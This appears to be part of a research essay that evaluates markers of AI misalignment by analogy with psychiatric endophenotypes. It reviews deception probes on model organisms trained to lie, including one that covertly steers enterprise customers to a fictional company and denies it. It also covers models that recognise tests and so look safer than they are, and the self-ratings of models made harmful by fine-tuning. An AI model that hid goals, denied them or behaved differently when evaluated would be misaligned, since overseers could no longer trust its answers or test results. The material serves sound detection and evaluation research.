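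Earlier detectors had trouble with lies that came from training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared lies that models told because of a prompt with lies that 13 model organisms told because of their training. For the three detectors that used activations or word probabilities, median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. These detectors therefore worked best on lies that don't meet the criterion of origin in training, since a prompted lie depends on the conversation. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration problem in a well-known 2025 study of probes. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, correcting it lowered the share of lies caught from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent.

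The newer probes seem to have recovered much of the lost accuracy. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.908 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.83 at the best threshold. Seven of the eight organisms in that test came from Cooney's group, but selecting clear cases tilts the comparison in the newer probes' favor.

Probes do worst on the third criterion. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their eighth organism to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved like the original model with users on a free plan. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the probe caught 94 per cent of the denials to enterprise customers but flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. The weights were identical, so the model still had the disposition to mislead enterprise customers when it was talking to free users, but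 the probe did not detect it then.

This isn't necessarily a fault in a lie detector. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts with free users may "believe" it has no hidden goal, in which case the denial is honest. But it means the probe detects a current state. Similarly, P50 gating in bipolar disorder is poor during mania and normal afterwards.

### What deception labels capture

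A probe can only be as good as its training labels, and deception is hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare some deceptive behaviour to an opossum playing dead, which misleads predators by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be following a learned rule without trying to make Alice believe anything. It is similarly unclear whether a model told to play a liar is trying to deceive anyone. Some prompts also appear to change what a model believes, so a statement labelled a lie may be sincere. Hollinsworth's group avoided part of the problem by looking for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions.

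Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two earlier probes on answers that sounded deceptive but were honest. In these answers, the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of giving only wrong answers, translating a liar's words, or speaking as a medieval peasant. The probes often flagged them as deceptive, so the probes had probably learned the style or subject of deceptive text as well as deception.

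Results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance. Matching probes to particular kinds of deception raised potential accuracy much more than looking for a single best probe did.

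These results don't show whether the activations a probe reads help to produce lies or only accompany them. Gupta and colleagues point out that the direction that best predicts a behaviour is often not the one that best controls it. They cite a 2024 study by Arditi and others as an example of stronger evidence. In that study, removing one direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests and barely changed their general abilities. Without a comparable result, a deception probe is best regarded as an index.

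### Features for awareness of being tested

If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the test will make it look safer than it is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two measures of this awareness: whether a model mentions unprompted that it is in a test, and whether it can distinguish tests from real use when asked. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

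Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal marker in six open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and others (2025). The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an evaluator. They took the average difference in activations as a direction and used it to separate real users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, which is about as good as P50 gating is at identifying patients. At several other layers, the result was worse than guessing. The original pairs were closely matched, but the two sets being separated also differed in topic, style and length, which could have affected the scores.

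The marker's origin in training is unusually clear because Olmo 3's developers released versions from several stages of training. The direction already separated the two kinds of message in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Separation improved after the first round of fine-tuning on example answers. The directions from that stage and the two later versions were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998, while their cosines with the base model's direction were 0.72 to 0.83.

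The marker correlated only weakly with what the models said. Another AI model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for signs that the tested model knew it was in a test, and the correlation between this rating and the marker's score stayed below 0.19 in absolute value. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers scored zero, and a correlation can't be large when so few answers show any signs. If 5 per cent do, a marker that picks them out with an AUROC of 0.7 will produce a rank correlation of only about 0.15. The low correlations are therefore compatible with a modest link or none, though in four of the six models random directions did at least as well.

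Steering gave a clearer result. Pushing activations towards the "test" side raised the average rating by up to about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points in three models. A fourth gave irregular results and sometimes produced no text. At full strength, the added vector was as large as the model's typical activations, so the intervention was large. The experiment shows that the direction can make a model talk about being tested, but it did not measure whether the model behaved better.

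The evidence on whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour is mixed. Heidari and colleagues note that Hua's group changed models' activations, which made the models act more as they would in ordinary use. They also cite a 2026 paper whose title says that evaluation awareness "Has Limited Effect on Behaviour".

Test awareness fits the criteria about illness and relatives poorly. All six models had the direction, so having it can't distinguish a risky model from a safe one, and recognising a test is not itself misbehaviour. How much a model's behaviour changes along the direction would be a better candidate. Researchers could measure this in several versions of one model and check whether the versions that change most are the ones that misbehave outside tests.

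### Models' ratings of their own harmfulness

Gottesman and Gould allowed "configured self-report data" as an endophenotype, so a model's description of itself can be a candidate even though it is an output and not an internal measurement. In February 2026, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested such self-descriptions in three sizes of GPT-4.1 (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*). They fine-tuned the models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned them again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage the models rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. In one version of the task, they rated themselves indirectly, by answering an unrelated question in a language that stood for one of the two traits.

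All scores in this table run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three model sizes. Before fine-tuning, harmfulness averaged 0.07.

| Fine-tuned on | Measure | After harmful training | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Harmful answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia | Self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Harmful answers | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code | Self-rating | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The ratings rose and fell with training, which suggests that they reflect a model's current state more than a lasting trait. But realignment may have removed whatever made the model harmful, whereas a patient in remission may keep the liability to schizophrenia. A fairer test of the third criterion would use a model that is harmful only in certain situations, such as the Bird Labs organism, and ask for its ratings in situations where it is not harmful.

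Even as a measure of the current state, the ratings could be badly wrong. The largest trivia model recovered well, with harmfulness falling from 0.80 to 0.18. But the average for all three models was 0.43, so the two smaller ones must still have averaged about 0.56, not much below their 0.67 before realignment. Their self-ratings averaged at most 0.21, since the average for all three was 0.14. Anyone relying on the ratings would have thought the smaller models had recovered too.

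Vaugrante and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 between harmfulness and self-ratings across 15 versions of three related models. Much of the correlation comes from the difference between the stages of training. The harmfulness scores use only the worst of ten answers to each question, so they overstate how harmful a typical answer was.

The models may have learned to give these ratings without examining their own tendencies. A model trained on wrong answers might describe itself as harmful because that suits the character it has adopted. Schulz and Scheuber suggest a control for this, a "told copy", in which the original model is shown the training examples in its conversation instead of being trained on them. If it gave the same ratings, reading the examples would be enough to explain them. None of the studies they reviewed had used this control.

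They also tested a related explanation on an earlier study, in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers correctly predicted that a human reader's score would change in the same ways, so GPT-4 might have been giving the answers that its training text made likely.

Nobody would expect editing a model's self-rating to make the model safer, so the rating is at most an index of misalignment, not a cause. The internal state behind the rating could still be a cause, but the study did not examine activations.

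### Exact copies and artificial cases

AI researchers can change a model's activations, record all of them, and run the same experiment again. They can also compare two copies of a model that differ only in their training, which is a better control than comparing identical twins. Schulz and Scheuber gave pairs of identical copies the same number of rewards for the same actions, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. If control over rewards made no difference, this would happen in about one in 65,000 experiments.

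But copies are not independent cases. The 13 model organisms from Cooney's group use seven designs and two successive versions of Qwen. Hollinsworth's eight all started from the later version. Thousands of answers from these models can give a precise estimate of how well a probe works on them, but are weak evidence of how well it would work on a model from another developer.

The organisms may also differ from models that become misaligned in ordinary training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good model organism should reliably show the intended behaviour but otherwise keep its original abilities. Most of the earlier studies it lists measured little besides the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

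Researchers need a reliable measure of misbehaviour to test any marker, and they don't always have one. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different AI judges and thresholds and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular opinions about art and design, and 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A marker that rises after harmful training might therefore rise after any unusual training, so researchers should also measure it in models trained on odd but harmless data.

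### Reproducing part of a disorder

Psychiatrists had a similar problem with animal models. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (Van den Berg, 2022) describes how researchers in the 1960s sometimes tried to reproduce a whole disorder in animals. When they separated infant monkeys from their mothers, the monkeys first screeched and cried and then became inactive, much as separated children did. In 1969 McKinney and Bunney took this as evidence that an animal model of depression was feasible.

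Later researchers doubted that an animal could match a diagnosis, partly because two people can both have depression without sharing a symptom. Gould and Gottesman proposed reproducing endophenotypes in animals instead, since a specific, measurable trait is easier to compare between species. They also expected geneticists to find the genes behind these traits soon. Those genes would show whether the animal's trait had the same cause as the patient's, but geneticists never found that evidence for most of the traits.

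An animal model can reproduce an endophenotype without reproducing the disorder. A mouse whose startle response is hardly weakened by a warning sound has one feature of schizophrenia, and that feature also occurs in other disorders. McKinney himself wrote in 1988 that there was no comprehensive animal model of any psychiatric syndrome. Similarly, a language model trained to deny a hidden goal reproduces the denial but not the case that most worries safety researchers, in which a system acquires a harmful goal without anyone intending it and pursues that goal in many situations.

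An animal model can also reproduce a behaviour for decades while researchers misunderstand its cause. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't escape later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. Researchers thought the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference, but passivity could instead be the normal response to prolonged shock, which animals learn to suppress when they have control. Both explanations predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

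As Schulz and Scheuber recount, Amat and colleagues separated the explanations by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could stop the shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to turn it, but the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the second explanation. A comparable experiment on a model organism would remove the activations that a deception probe reads and then ask the model about its hidden goal. If it began to answer truthfully and otherwise behaved as before, those activations probably contribute to its lying.
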